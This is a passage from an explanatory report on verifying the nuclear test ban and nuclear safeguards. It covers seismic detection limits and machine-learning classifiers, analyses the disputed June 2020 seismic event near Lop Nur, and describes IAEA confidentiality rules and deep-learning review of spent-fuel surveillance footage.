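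### What a lower threshold costs

Magnitude is a logarithmic scale, so a method that works on signals with a tenth of the amplitude lowers the detection threshold by one unit:

log₁₀(10) = 1

A network that reliably finds events of magnitude 4.0 and above might find 100 a month. Earthquakes are about ten times more common with each unit decrease in magnitude, so with a threshold of 3.0 the network would find about 1,000 events a month, including any explosion whose signal is at least a tenth as strong as the weakest it could find before.

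This would give the analysts much more work. Half the entries in the automatic list are now false, so they examine 200 entries a month to confirm 100 events. If that proportion held after the change, they would examine 2,000 to confirm 1,000. At five minutes each, the work would grow from about 17 hours a month to 167. The increase would probably be larger, because the software is unlikely to be as reliable with faint signals as with strong ones. For the aftershocks of a single large earthquake off Sumatra in 2012, CTBTO staff had to sort about a million cross-correlation detections into events. The IDC has no plans to monitor events that only one or two primary stations detect, because the number to review would grow so fast.

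The tenfold improvement that Kitov says cross-correlation can achieve is also the best case. Bobrov and colleagues found a two- to threefold improvement in the North Atlantic, equivalent to 0.3 to 0.5 magnitude units. If the number of events grows tenfold per magnitude unit, it should also increase two- to threefold, which is roughly consistent with the approximate doubling they found.

Kitov used the same rule to estimate how much the bulletin misses. He counted the events of each size that the IDC had found between 2003 and 2025 in a large area around north-western China. As magnitude decreased, the counts rose as expected until about magnitude 4.0, then fell increasingly short of the expected numbers, so many small earthquakes there must be missing from the bulletin. The counts don't show whether the stations recorded these earthquakes, but Kitov's experience with cross-correlation suggests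 that they recorded a large portion. He has used the method to re-examine the days around the disputed event of June 2020.

People can also lower the detection threshold if they have the time. For two weeks of May 2010, the analysts' normal list had 1,650 events, and an intensive second search that started from that list raised the total to about 11,000. Many of the added events might not satisfy the IDC's rules, but the gap is so wide that some of what looks like a limit of the model must be due to a shortage of analysts.

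### Neural networks and borrowed training data

That catalogue of 11,000 events is also a harder test for neural networks than the usual bulletin. In *International Monitoring System 3-component seismic signal detection*, Heck, Garcia and Tibi (2023) used it to compare versions of PhaseNet, a widely used network that estimates the probability that a P or S wave is arriving at each instant of a recording. They trained some versions on 14 years of IMS recordings and used eight others that had already been trained on data from outside the IMS. Each version replaced the short-term to long-term ratio in a processing chain like the IDC's.

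The borrowed models found about as many true signals as the models trained on IMS data, but they raised roughly ten times as many false alarms. On a score from 0 to 1 that combines completeness and correctness, the best IMS-trained model reached 0.49 and the best borrowed one 0.24. The IMS-trained models did better mainly because their training data included long stretches of IMS station recordings with no signals, which helped them reject noise. When Heck and colleagues added more of these stretches to the training set, the share of detections that were correct rose from 15 to 40 percent, while the share of real signals found fell from 60 to 50 percent.

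This is fairly encouraging for outsiders. Open data seem to be good enough to train a neural network to recognize seismic waves, but they lack the background noise of particular stations. Outsiders can get that noise freely for the open stations but need a vDEC contract for the rest. Heck and colleagues work at Sandia, an American government laboratory, and did not face this obstacle.

Another difficulty is that the IMS has to detect events thousands of kilometres away, whereas most open training sets contain nearby earthquakes, whose waves have higher frequencies. *Evaluating PhaseNet on Teleseismic Data with MsPASS* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect using 1.6 million openly available recordings of distant earthquakes from a network of American stations. PhaseNet trained on earthquakes in northern California found 4.1 percent of the P waves that analysts had marked. The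 same model, trained from scratch on the distant earthquakes, found 34.5 percent. A version about 120 times larger found 42.5 percent but ran at an eighth of the speed on a graphics processor.

Better-matched training data evidently mattered far more than a bigger model, and these data were open. The size of the jump should be treated with some caution, though, because Ma and colleagues gave PhaseNet one component of ground motion and filled the other two channels with zeros, and only the retrained models had been trained on such input. They also counted a detection as correct only if it came within a tenth of a second of the analyst's mark, which is strict for a slow, distant wave. Heck and colleagues, who gave the networks all three components, were surprised to find that two of the eight borrowed models did well on distant signals. *Deep Learning Approaches for Local to Teleseismic Earthquake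 Detection and Phase Picking* (2025) reports that models trained only on local events often fail on distant ones and that models trained without pure noise struggle with it, which is consistent with both sets of results.

Government institutes have since trained networks for the treaty's stations. Steinberg and Gaebler (2025), of Germany's Federal Institute for Geosciences and Natural Resources, retrained PhaseNet and a second network on arrivals from the Reviewed Event Bulletins of 2013 to 2023. Their paper, *Deep learning based phase picking on seismological IMS stations*, examines whether ready-made models would be good enough without retraining. PhaseNet was designed for single stations, so it does not use the arrays that give the IMS much of its sensitivity. Kohler, Dando and colleagues (2025) adapted it to arrays at the Norwegian institute NORSAR. In *Deep learning for seismic array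 processing pipelines*, they report clear improvements over the standard methods for events in northern Europe.

### Six explosions to learn from

Even a perfect detector would do little to help determine whether an event was an explosion. North Korea's six nuclear tests are the only declared ones since the IMS began reporting, whereas earthquakes supply tens of thousands of labelled examples a year. To train a classifier, researchers have to fill the explosion class with mine blasts, chemical explosions, simulations or nuclear tests from before the IMS.

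Records of older nuclear tests have proved useful for training algorithms. *Global Nuclear Explosion Discrimination Using a Convolutional Neural Network* (2023) describes a network trained on historical records to sort P waves into earthquakes, underground nuclear explosions and noise. It classified more than 95 percent of the validation data correctly and gave promising results on the North Korean tests, which the researchers had kept out of the training set. The preprint, *Global nuclear blast discrimination using a convolutional neural network*, explains that they had to discard weak recordings because these made the model worse. That shrank an already small training set and removed the signals most like those of a small clandestine test.

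States tested repeatedly at the same few sites, which can inflate a classifier's measured accuracy. If recordings from one site appear in both the training and the test data, the network may learn to recognise the local rock instead of the explosion. Barama and Kong (2025), in *Global and Regional Explosion Discrimination*, guarded against this by separating the two sets by source location. They adapted the earlier network to stations within about 2,200 kilometres of the source and reached an accuracy of around 90 percent. Their training set of 25,170 nuclear recordings used each original three times with the arrival shifted, which suggests some 8,400 distinct recordings. Adding seismological features, such as the direction of the first motion and the rate at which the signal dies away, brought only small gains. The lower accuracy cannot be attributed solely to the limited number of labelled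 recordings, since regional recordings also vary more than distant ones.

Substitutes for nuclear tests have their own problems. *Convolutional Neural Networks Versus P/S Amplitude Ratios in Low-Yield Seismic Event Discrimination* (2025) examined how well classifiers carry over from the United States to the Kiruna mine in northern Sweden. The American explosions were near the surface and the Swedish blasts were 800 to 900 metres down, and the researchers could not tell whether differences in rock or in blasting did more to limit the transfer. In *Machine-Learning Event Classification in North-East China using augmented data*, Jemberie (2025) used simulated recordings for half of the explosion class. The other half consisted of real shallow events that he labelled as explosions by assumption.

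*Semisupervised Learning for Seismic Monitoring Applications*, a Sandia study, comes closer to isolating the effect of missing labels. In regions where an ordinary classifier did badly, also training it on recordings of unknown cause made it significantly more accurate. The recordings evidently contained information that the classifier could not learn from the labelled examples alone. Researchers can't add more confirmed nuclear explosions, but they could train the same network on a tenth, a half and then all of the past nuclear tests. If accuracy were still rising when all the tests were included, that would indicate that a shortage of labels was limiting it.

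Better statistics can also get more from the existing labels. The Royal Astronomical Society's *End of nuclear secrecy?* reports a method that raised accuracy on known American tests from 82 to 99 percent. The method also identified all six North Korean tests, according to ANU Reporter's *New method to more accurately spot underground nuclear tests*. Part of the limit that seemed to come from the labels therefore came from the model. Insiders and outsiders are in much the same position here, because both can use large collections of old test recordings, apart from any that governments have kept to themselves.

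Even a classifier that is 99 percent accurate would raise many false alarms, because nearly every event is an earthquake. At the rate of the 2012 evaluation, the Reviewed Event Bulletin gains about 32,000 events a year. If a classifier mistook 1 percent of them for explosions, it would raise about 320 false alarms in a year that most likely had no nuclear test. Combining results from several stations would remove many of these, and analysts could check the rest. Lowering the threshold by one magnitude unit would produce ten times as many false alarms, and they would come from small events, for which the old tests provide the fewest examples.

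## The disputed seismic event near Lop Nur in June 2020

On 22 June 2020, an IMS station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan recorded a faint signal from the direction of Lop Nur, the site in north-western China where the country tested nuclear weapons until 1996. The United States says China secretly tested another one. China denies it, and the CTBTO says its data are not enough to determine the cause. Every signatory government can get the recording, so restricted access does not explain the disagreement.

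### The accusation and the replies

On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020. He said China had concealed the tests by decoupling, which means setting off a device in a large underground cavity so that it shakes the surrounding rock less. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) calls this the first direct US accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory. In 2019 the State Department had only expressed concern about activity at the Lop Nur site.

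The CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, replied the same day in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2026). He said that the IMS had detected nothing with the characteristics of a nuclear test on the day of the alleged test, and that later, more detailed analyses had not changed this. He added that the network can detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. NPR (2026) reported on 11 February that the arms control researcher Jeffrey Lewis had also found no sign of a test in public seismic data. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, said on 11 February that the accusation was "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own testing, which President Trump had announced the previous October.

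*U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports that on 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, told an audience at a Washington think tank about a magnitude 2.75 event at Lop Nur, recorded about 450 miles (725 kilometres) away in Kazakhstan. Yeaw saw "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion". Later that day Floyd (2026) said that the IMS had detected two very small events 12 seconds apart at 09:18 UTC, and gave approximate coordinates for each. Both were far below the 500-tonne level, and the data alone were not enough to assess their cause with confidence.

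The CTBTO's two replies are compatible, although they sound contradictory. Osugi's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) finds it unclear why only the second mentioned the events. Floyd first answered whether anything that day looked like a nuclear test, and then what the network had recorded at one specific time. Faint signals are also much easier to find when the time is known. When Kitov reprocessed the data, he set his detector to allow about one detection a minute at each station, or about 1,440 a day. Nearly all of these are irrelevant, and someone who knows the minute has only one or two to examine.

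Yeaw returned to the subject in Geneva on 23 February. VCDNP (2026), a Vienna disarmament centre, records that he named the Makanchi station and spoke of a "probable explosion", a more cautious wording than he had used six days earlier. He said the signal indicated a single blast, which would make a mining explosion less likely because mines usually fire many charges in quick succession. China's ambassador, Jian Shen, again rejected the accusation.

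### Where the signal came from

A single station can locate an event only roughly. Makanchi is an array, so the delays between its sensors give a direction. The distance comes from the time between the P wave and the slower S wave:

d = Δt × v_P v_S / (v_P − v_S)

Here Δt is the time between the arrivals of the two waves, and v_P and v_S are their speeds. At typical speeds of 8 and 4.6 kilometres a second, an error of one second in Δt moves the estimated location by about 11 kilometres. An error of one degree in direction moves it by about 13 kilometres at the distance Yeaw gave. Both errors grow as the signal gets weaker, and the error in Δt is larger for an explosion because its S wave is faint and hard to time.

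The CTBTO located the two signals about 60 kilometres apart, but this gap may be only measurement error. Both locations are between 860 and 885 kilometres from the Makanchi station, in directions that differ by less than 4 degrees, so the signals could easily have come from the same place.

The distance from the test site is harder to dismiss. Osugi puts the CTBTO's coordinates well over 100 kilometres from the site, and their distance from Makanchi is some 150 kilometres greater than the one Yeaw gave. If the CTBTO relied on Makanchi alone, it could have placed an event at the test site at those coordinates only by misjudging Δt by about 14 seconds. That is possible if someone mistook one type of wave for another. Otherwise the event probably happened outside the test site. Norway's NORSAR, which found the signal independently, said in a release quoted by Liang that the location "cannot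 be tightly constrained".

A much stronger event occurred later the same day, at 10:38 UTC, roughly 200 kilometres from Lop Nur, with a magnitude of about 4. Even with data from 17 stations, its location in the catalogue of EMSC, a European earthquake centre, is uncertain by up to 22 kilometres in one direction and 3 in the other. None of the stations was to the east or south-east, where most of China is.

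Knowing the event's depth would help identify it, because a source tens of kilometres down cannot be an explosion. Seismologists generally need a station close to the event or clear echoes from the surface to measure depth. At 725 kilometres, the signals from a shallow blast and an earthquake 10 kilometres down have nearly the same arrival times, and a small shift in the assumed time of the event cancels the difference.

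### Explosion or earthquake

The seismologist Dengler (2026) explains in *A Nuclear Test in China, Maybe* that an explosion pushes outward in all directions and so produces a strong P wave and very little S wave. An earthquake, in which rock slides along a fault, normally produces a stronger S wave. Ben Dando, NORSAR's head of seismology and verification, told Brumfiel that the ratio of P to S waves in the Makanchi recording fits an explosion. But the signal was weak, and only one station had recorded it. He thought an earthquake was still possible and that nobody could "confirm or deny" a nuclear test.

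The number of stations matters because earthquakes send strong P waves in some directions and weak ones in others, so an ordinary earthquake can look like an explosion at a station in the wrong direction. Several stations around the event would reveal the pattern. Small earthquakes are also common. Earthquakes usually become ten times as frequent with each one-unit drop in magnitude, so there are about 18 of magnitude 2.75 or more for every one of magnitude 4 or more. Some of the small ones will have misleading ratios at Makanchi.

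Good recordings can settle whether a seismic event was an earthquake or a nuclear test, even near Lop Nur. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022) studied a magnitude 4.8 event close to the test site in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake*. They found that the waves recorded at stations across central Asia resembled those from past earthquakes more than those from past nuclear tests. The signal from this event would have been about a hundred times stronger than that from a magnitude 2.75 event.

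The most detailed case for a nuclear test is *China’s Secret Nuclear Tests*, published in August 2026 by SWP, a German foreign policy institute. It interprets the second signal as the collapse of the cavity where the first explosion had taken place. It cites a State Department estimate that the explosion had an apparent yield of 10 tonnes. If the cavity muffled the explosion, the actual yield would be at least 200 to 400 tonnes, more than a legal experiment with conventional explosives would produce. Even so, SWP calls the evidence inconclusive.

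The larger yield in this argument depends on assuming decoupling, so it is not evidence that China was hiding a nuclear explosion. Without that assumption, the event was about 10 tonnes, or 3 to 15 in NORSAR's estimate, which conventional explosives can easily produce. The treaty's voluntary scheme for announcing large chemical blasts covers only those of at least 300 tonnes, so China would have had no reason to announce one this small even if the scheme had been in force. A cavity collapse is plausible if both signals came from the same place, but the recording is too poor to show whether they did.

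Even proof of an explosion would not show that it was nuclear. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), a Polish analysis, suggests that it could have been a powerful conventional detonation or a permitted experiment without a nuclear chain reaction. Radioactive material could settle the question, but Osugi notes that nobody has announced detecting any from June 2020. The lack of a reported detection is weak evidence against a nuclear test, since the CTBTO's stations also found none after North Korea's 2017 test, which was at least a few hundred times larger.

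### Two searches that settled nothing

Kitov applied cross-correlation, which looks for signals resembling those of earlier events, to IMS recordings from 21 to 23 June. He searched three days because news reports had not made clear whether the date was local or UTC. The area he searched included both locations given by the CTBTO. The software produced 30 events (12 on 21 June, 12 on 22 June and 6 on 23 June), which no analyst has reviewed. Twenty fell between 06:00 and 15:00 UTC, which Kitov takes as a sign of mining and other industrial activity.

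The 09:18 signals fall in the same part of the day, but Kitov does not list the times of his events, so his study does not show whether they are among the 12. That seems unlikely, because he used 76 earlier events as templates for an area of about 580,000 square kilometres, or one for every 7,700. At a station as close as Makanchi, even a generous reach of 10 kilometres per template would cover only about 4 percent of the area. More distant stations allow wider spacing but receive weaker signals. Kitov's software also requires enough evidence from stations that often detect events in the area, and one station would probably not provide it.

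Even in Kitov's best case, cross-correlation would lower the threshold in that region only from magnitude 4.0 to 3.0, still above Yeaw's 2.75. Liang cites a more optimistic 2020 report by Anna Péczeli and Bruce Goodwin, two experts at a US weapons laboratory, who wrote that recordings of past tests might let the IMS detect new ones at known sites with yields as low as a few tonnes. This would work best for an explosion close to an old one and recorded by the same station. But the IMS archive begins after China's last declared test, so it contains no Chinese test to use as a template.

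In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Rodgers and Bermudez compared commercial satellite images of the northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020. They saw no significant change, even though the second image was taken only three days after the event. They point out that a test could have taken place in another part of the site, or in the same tunnels without visible effects. A cavity deep underground need not disturb the surface. They also searched several public databases and found no seismic event at Lop Nur on 22 June.

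### Chinese stations and the missing inspection

US officials blame China for some of the uncertainty. According to PISM, the State Department said in its 2020 compliance report that China had blocked the CTBTO's access to its seismic sensors. In April 2020 a CTBTO spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that data transmission from China's five stations had been interrupted from 2018 but had been continuous since the end of August 2019. Unless the stations stopped transmitting again after April, they were sending data in June. The nearest Chinese seismic station in the network, at Lanzhou, is roughly 1,400 kilometres from Lop Nur, about twice as far as Makanchi, so its data would probably have added little.

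Newsday reports that Yeaw accused China of refusing, in earlier talks, to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as the United States allows near its own test site in Nevada. Stations that close could have recorded the magnitude 2.75 event clearly and from several sides. Shen's reply, as quoted by Newsday, addressed the alleged test but not the stations.

The treaty's negotiators expected disputes of this kind. Under the treaty, a government could ask China to clarify the event and could request an on-site inspection, which at least 30 of the 51 members of the organisation's executive council would have to approve. But the treaty must enter into force first, and it still lacks nine of the 44 ratifications it needs. The United States, which made the accusation, and China are both among the nine countries that have not ratified, so both are blocking an inspection.

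An inspection would also have needed a better location than the CTBTO could supply. An inspection area may cover no more than 1,000 square kilometres and extend no more than 50 kilometres in any direction. No such area could contain both of the CTBTO's points, and an area drawn around either point would miss the test site. The United States could have used its own intelligence to propose a different area.

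An inspection now would be too late to collect some of the best evidence. Xenon-133, one of the radioactive gases that inspectors sample, has a half-life of about five days, so any released in 2020 is no longer measurable. Drilling into the right cavity could still recover longer-lived radioactive debris, but inspectors would have to know where to drill.

Governments can arrange visits without the treaty. SWP reports that the Biden administration invited observers from China, Russia, Britain and France to the Nevada site, and that China and Russia declined. In September 2026 the Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026), reported that the United States had been holding quiet talks with China. *Trump-Xi Jinping, the nuclear dossier emerges* (Williams, 2026) says that American officials had asked China to answer the accusations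 during meetings in Geneva, New York and Casablanca.

In October CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) relayed a CNN report that the United States and China were discussing visits to each other's nuclear facilities, an idea China had raised first. According to a Chinese account of the same report, 观察者网's *美媒：中美正讨论互访核设施可能性* (2026), the talks were informal and had also touched on test sites. Reuters could not confirm the talks. Visits might make a future test harder to hide, but an escorted tour is unlikely to show what happened in 2020.

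### Which limits applied

The main obstacle for anyone relying on the IMS was the limit on what the network could observe. NORSAR had the recording, had long experience with such signals and knew the exact minute to examine, but it could neither confirm nor refute the accusation. Publishing the recording would let more people analyse it, but they would still have data from only one station. Floyd made a similar point on 23 February, when he told the Conference on Disarmament that the IMS registers extremely small events but cannot determine the origin of all of them, and that existing technology could improve the network at a cost (*Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd*, 2026).

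The argument that access was a limit depends on recordings from outside the IMS. SWP states that national monitoring stations also recorded the event. If they did, some government may have the second and third recordings that NORSAR lacked. Outsiders did face a milder access limit in early February, when Lewis and CSIS were searching public sources for an event that public catalogues did not list. Once the time and magnitude were public, better access to the IMS would only have given them what NORSAR already had.

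The recording was harder to interpret because nobody has a confirmed Chinese test of similar size to compare it with. According to Waldhauser, Lop Nur has had at least 22 underground tests, with magnitudes between about 4.5 and 6.5. Even the smallest would have produced a signal more than 50 times as strong as that of the magnitude 2.75 event in June 2020.

The United States is trying to fill this gap with chemical explosives. On 30 September 2026 it set off an underground blast to improve its detection of low-yield tests (The Straits Times, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*, 2026). The blast was meant to imitate a decoupled nuclear explosion (Trevithick, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, 2026). Such experiments provide examples with a known cause. However, waves travel differently through the rock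 around Lop Nur, and a model cannot learn from chemical blasts to recognise a nuclear one.

It is harder to rule out that better models would help settle the dispute. Dengler guesses that AI is one reason the event resurfaced after almost six years, since machine learning has become better at telling explosions from earthquakes. She offers no evidence for this, and Yeaw's stated reason was a comparison with historic explosions and earthquakes. NORSAR also found an explosion-like wave ratio, so the two sides disagree more about how much a single measurement can prove than about the measurement itself. A better model might extract something else from the same few minutes of data, but nobody could check its answer without confirmed examples of this size or more evidence about the event.

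The US government may face only a use limit. Yeaw declined to tell NPR whether it had intelligence beyond the seismic data. RSN's *U.S. Accuses China of Secretive Nuclear Test as Arms-Control Agreements Lapse* cites two people familiar with US monitoring, who linked the accusation to internal government reports from 2020 about low-yield activity at Lop Nur. Weitz, of the Hudson Institute, writes that the government released only selected intelligence. Officials have good reasons to protect their sources, and the intelligence they have withheld may be far stronger than what they have published, but it may also be wrong. PISM recalls that in 1997 the CIA at first mistook an earthquake for a Russian nuclear test. Seismologists outside the government helped correct that mistake because several stations had recorded the earthquake clearly, but for the 2020 event they had to rely on the Makanchi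 station.

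## Confidential safeguards data and AI review of inspection cameras

Every signatory government could get the recording of the 2020 event near Lop Nur, but the signal was too faint to settle the dispute. The IAEA's cameras, by contrast, take clear pictures inside nuclear plants day and night, but hardly anyone outside the agency and the inspected state may see them. The agency has still managed to train neural networks on some of this footage and uses them at a few plants.

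### What the agency collects

Safeguards start with bookkeeping. For plants that handle nuclear material in bulk, for example as powder or gas, the agency draws up a balance:

unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of uranium, receives 200, ships 180 and ends with 519, one kilogram is unaccounted for. Every measurement has some error, so the amount unaccounted for is almost never exactly zero. Statisticians have to judge whether measurement error could explain the missing kilogram.

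Seals show whether anyone has opened a container between inspectors' visits. Inspectors use samples of nuclear material to check the state's accounts, and environmental samples, such as dust wiped from surfaces, can reveal work that the state never declared. The agency analyses samples at its own laboratories near Vienna and through a network of 26 qualified laboratories, including some in China, Russia and the United States, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Many of the cameras and radiation sensors send their data straight to the agency's offices, so inspectors don't have to travel to collect it.

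The agency also uses open sources, including news, scientific papers, trade data and commercial satellite images. Outside analysts can get most of these too, but they have no access to the rest of what the agency collects.

### Three rules on secrecy

The oldest confidentiality rule is Article VII.F of the agency's Statute, which forbids the director general and staff from disclosing industrial secrets or other confidential information they learn through their work.

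INFCIRC/153 is the model for safeguards agreements with states that have renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its paragraph 5 requires the agency as a whole to take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets. The agency may not publish information it obtains in carrying out an agreement, or pass it to any state, organisation or person, with two exceptions. It may give specific information to its 35-state Board of Governors and to staff who need it for their safeguards duties, but only as far as carrying out the agreement requires. It may also publish summaries of the nuclear material under safeguards if the Board decides to and the states concerned agree.

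The Additional Protocol gives inspectors wider access in the states that accept it, and its Article 15 requires a stringent system for protecting secrets. The system must cover how information is handled, the terms of staff employment and what happens after a breach, and the Board must approve it and review it periodically. The Board approved the current system in 1997 because the new protocol would soon bring in a wider range of information from states.

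Paragraph 5 matters to an AI developer because it covers everything the agency obtains through an agreement, however harmless. It restricts a year of pictures of an empty corridor as much as the layout of an enrichment plant. It also makes no exception for research, whereas the test-ban treaty protects scientific exchange.

But the paragraph restricts only the agency. A state may show outsiders footage of its own plant if its laws allow it, much as the host of a seismic station may publish the recordings.

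### Who may see what, and why states insist

Inside the agency, staff classify each piece of information, and a person may see it only if their work requires it. The safeguards department keeps its most sensitive material on a network that is not connected to the internet. For each state, an evaluation group drawn from the department assesses all the relevant information, so an inspector who works on one country does not automatically get access to another's footage. The Board receives an annual safeguards report and decides whether to release a summary, so the public learns the agency's conclusions but very little of the evidence.

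Plant operators have commercial reasons to want the pictures kept confidential, since the agency recruits staff from many countries, some with competing nuclear industries. The pictures could also help a thief or an attacker, because they show when material moves and which areas the cameras miss. Pictures of an enrichment plant might even help another state build one, which would defeat the purpose of safeguards.

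States can make their cooperation depend on confidentiality, as Coe and Vaynman's argument about inspections implies. A rule that let the agency share footage would help it little if states responded by allowing fewer cameras or, as Iran has done, withholding the recordings.

### Days of footage

Agency cameras often watch the pool where a reactor's used fuel cools. After some years, workers load the fuel into a heavy container called a cask and take it to dry storage. The operator declares these transfers. An inspector then reviews the footage to confirm that the casks match the declaration and that nothing else left the pool.

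*Deep Learning Techniques To Increase Productivity Of Safeguards Surveillance Review* (Thomas, Passerini et al., 2021) reports that at some plants it takes an inspector several working days to review one month of video. The review also has a deadline, because the agency aims to detect the diversion of 8 kilograms of plutonium in used fuel, roughly enough for a bomb, within three months.

Older review software detects scene changes, black images and missing scenes, according to *Using deep machine learning to conduct object-based identification and motion detection*, a contribution to an IAEA symposium. A scene change may be caused by a cask, but also by a crane, a worker or a lamp being switched on. Inspectors therefore still find most of the relevant events by eye, which is slow and prone to error.

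### How a neural network reviews an image

An object detector is a neural network that finds and labels things in a picture. It receives the image as numbers, one or more for each pixel, and passes them through layers of small filters. Early layers respond to simple features such as edges, and later ones to combinations of these, such as the outline of a cask. The output is a set of boxes, each with a label and a score between 0 and 1. To train the detector, people draw the correct boxes on example images, and an algorithm adjusts the filters until the network's boxes match theirs.

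The software has to follow objects from one image to the next, because a box drawn around an object in a single image doesn't show whether the object has moved. A cask that stays in the same place for a month is of no interest, but one that was over the pool in the morning and at the door in the afternoon may be very important. *Deep Learning Systems for Increased Safeguards Surveillance Review Productivity* (Thomas, Alessandrello and colleagues, 2021) reports some early success in detecting when casks entered or left a pool, using a recurrent network, a type that carries information forward from earlier frames.

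The user also has to set a threshold, the minimum score a box needs for the software to report it. In an invented example, the footage contains 100 casks. With a high threshold, the detector reports 61 objects, of which 60 are casks. Its precision, the share of reports that are correct, is 98 percent, but its recall, the share of casks it finds, is 60 percent. With a low threshold, it reports 125 objects, of which 95 are casks, so recall rises to 95 percent and precision falls to 76 percent. Safeguards need a low threshold, because a false report takes a few seconds to dismiss, while missing a cask could mean missing a diversion.

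### From 2,384 images to seven plants

The 2021 trial by Thomas and colleagues tested whether a detector could find casks at all. The agency and two American government laboratories, Brookhaven and Sandia, labelled 2,384 images from 23 cameras at five plants. They trained a widely used detector called YOLOv3 on about 1,900 of the images and tested it on the other 475. It scored 92.9 percent on mean average precision, which is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold changes. The number of casks the detector misses depends on the threshold an inspector picks, so this score doesn't mean that it missed 7 percent of them.

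The test images were chosen at random, so they almost certainly came from the same 23 cameras as the training images. The trial therefore showed that the detector could recognise casks in rooms it had been trained on.

The agency concentrated on light-water reactors, the most common type, and CANDU reactors, a Canadian design, because so many are under safeguards that reviewing their footage is a particularly heavy burden. By 2024 it had a system that followed casks from the pool to dry storage at CANDU plants. *Tracking Spent Fuel Movements with a Modular Deep Learning System* (Thomas, Pollack and colleagues, 2024) reports that the system was far more accurate in tests than the usual motion detection. The software analyses footage automatically on the agency's own servers, so the inspector does not have to wait for it. It flags possible events in the review program and fills in a draft list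 of activities, and the inspector decides what they mean.

In August 2025 the IAEA reported that it had authorised deep-learning review of camera footage at seven facilities in Canada and validated it for one in Japan. It said the method substantially reduces inspectors' review time but did not give the hours saved or an error rate. Seven facilities is a small share of those under safeguards, since the agency applies safeguards in most of the world's countries.

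The clearest published figure comes from the European Union, whose inspectorate, Euratom, checks plants alongside the IAEA. The Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026) describes a tool that reduced the events needing close manual review from 700 to 11 over six months. At five minutes per event, that would cut an inspector's review time from about 58 hours to less than one. Euratom is now introducing the tool across the EU, and the IAEA plans to build it into its own review program.

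The Joint Research Centre, which is the European Commission's research service, writes that the tool still spots everything that matters, but it gives no miss rate. Eleven events would be too few to establish one. Suppose all 11 were real and the tool had missed nothing. If p is the true share of events that it misses, the chance of such a clean result is

(1 − p)¹¹

This probability falls to 5 percent only when p reaches about 24 percent, so the result would be compatible with a tool that misses almost a quarter of real events. To show with the same confidence that the tool misses less than 1 percent, inspectors would need about 300 real events with no misses. They may well have that many from other cameras and periods, in which case publishing the total would reveal very little about any plant.

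### Does a model work at the next plant?

Reactor halls differ in their lighting, camera angles, cranes and casks, so a detector that works well in one may fail in another. Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues, who include IAEA staff, therefore decided against a single model for all plants. Their tool, which Euratom is introducing, trains a separate model for each camera and each area of interest (*Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance*, 2026).

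An inspector can train a model for each camera without labelling thousands of pictures by hand. Most of the model is ready-made. A large vision network, already trained on other images, turns each picture into a list of numbers that summarises its content, and only a small classifier on top has to learn which of that camera's pictures are relevant. The software selects the images from which it would learn most, a technique known as active learning. The inspector labels these, and the software then applies the labels to similar images.

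This approach also largely avoids the question of whether the agency may pool footage from different states. Paragraph 5 of INFCIRC/153 lets staff see a state's information only as far as the agency needs it to carry out its agreement with that state. On a strict reading, staff could not use Canadian footage to train a model for Japan, because Canada's agreement doesn't require it. On a looser reading they could, since better review software helps the agency carry out every agreement, including Canada's. As with test-ban data, the model's weights might also retain some of the footage.

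A state could remove the doubt by consenting. Twenty-three states and the European Commission already have formal programmes to support the agency's technical work, and some of these programmes provide access to plants for testing equipment. If a few of these states consented, their data might be varied enough to test whether a detector works at a plant that was not in its training data.

General-purpose models may make pooling less important. At a January 2025 workshop, experts told the IAEA that models trained on both images and text can give useful results with very few labelled examples (IAEA, *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, 2025). *FatCat* (Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues, 2026) describes review tools built on such models and tried on images from a training exercise. The software processed the images overnight, and participants liked being able to query them in ordinary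 words. Their approval suggests that the tools are convenient, but it can't be used to estimate how many events the tools would miss at a working plant.

### Ten anomalies in a million images

Real anomalies in camera footage are rare, so false alarms are as much of a problem here as they are for seismic classifiers. The following numbers are assumptions. Ten cameras that each take a picture every five minutes produce about a million images a year. Ten of those images show something that should not have happened. The model flags 99 percent of the anomalous images (its sensitivity) and passes 99 percent of the ordinary ones (its specificity). The expected numbers of alarms are

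real alarms = 10 × 0.99 ≈ 10

false alarms = 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

Only about one alarm in a thousand is real. The model is still worth having, because the inspector has about 10,000 images to look at instead of a million. At five seconds each, the review takes about 14 hours instead of about 1,400. But an inspector who has just dismissed 900 false alarms in a row may well dismiss a real one too.

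The raw number overstates the problem because consecutive images look alike. A lamp left on overnight might set off a hundred alarms that an inspector can reject at a glance. This is one reason to count events instead of images, as the Joint Research Centre does.

A second sensor would also reduce false alarms. If a radiation monitor had the same error rates as the camera and its errors were unrelated to the camera's, requiring both to raise an alarm would leave about 100 false ones. The share of anomalies detected would fall slightly, to 98 percent. But the errors would sometimes be related, since a routine, declared fuel transfer could set off both sensors.

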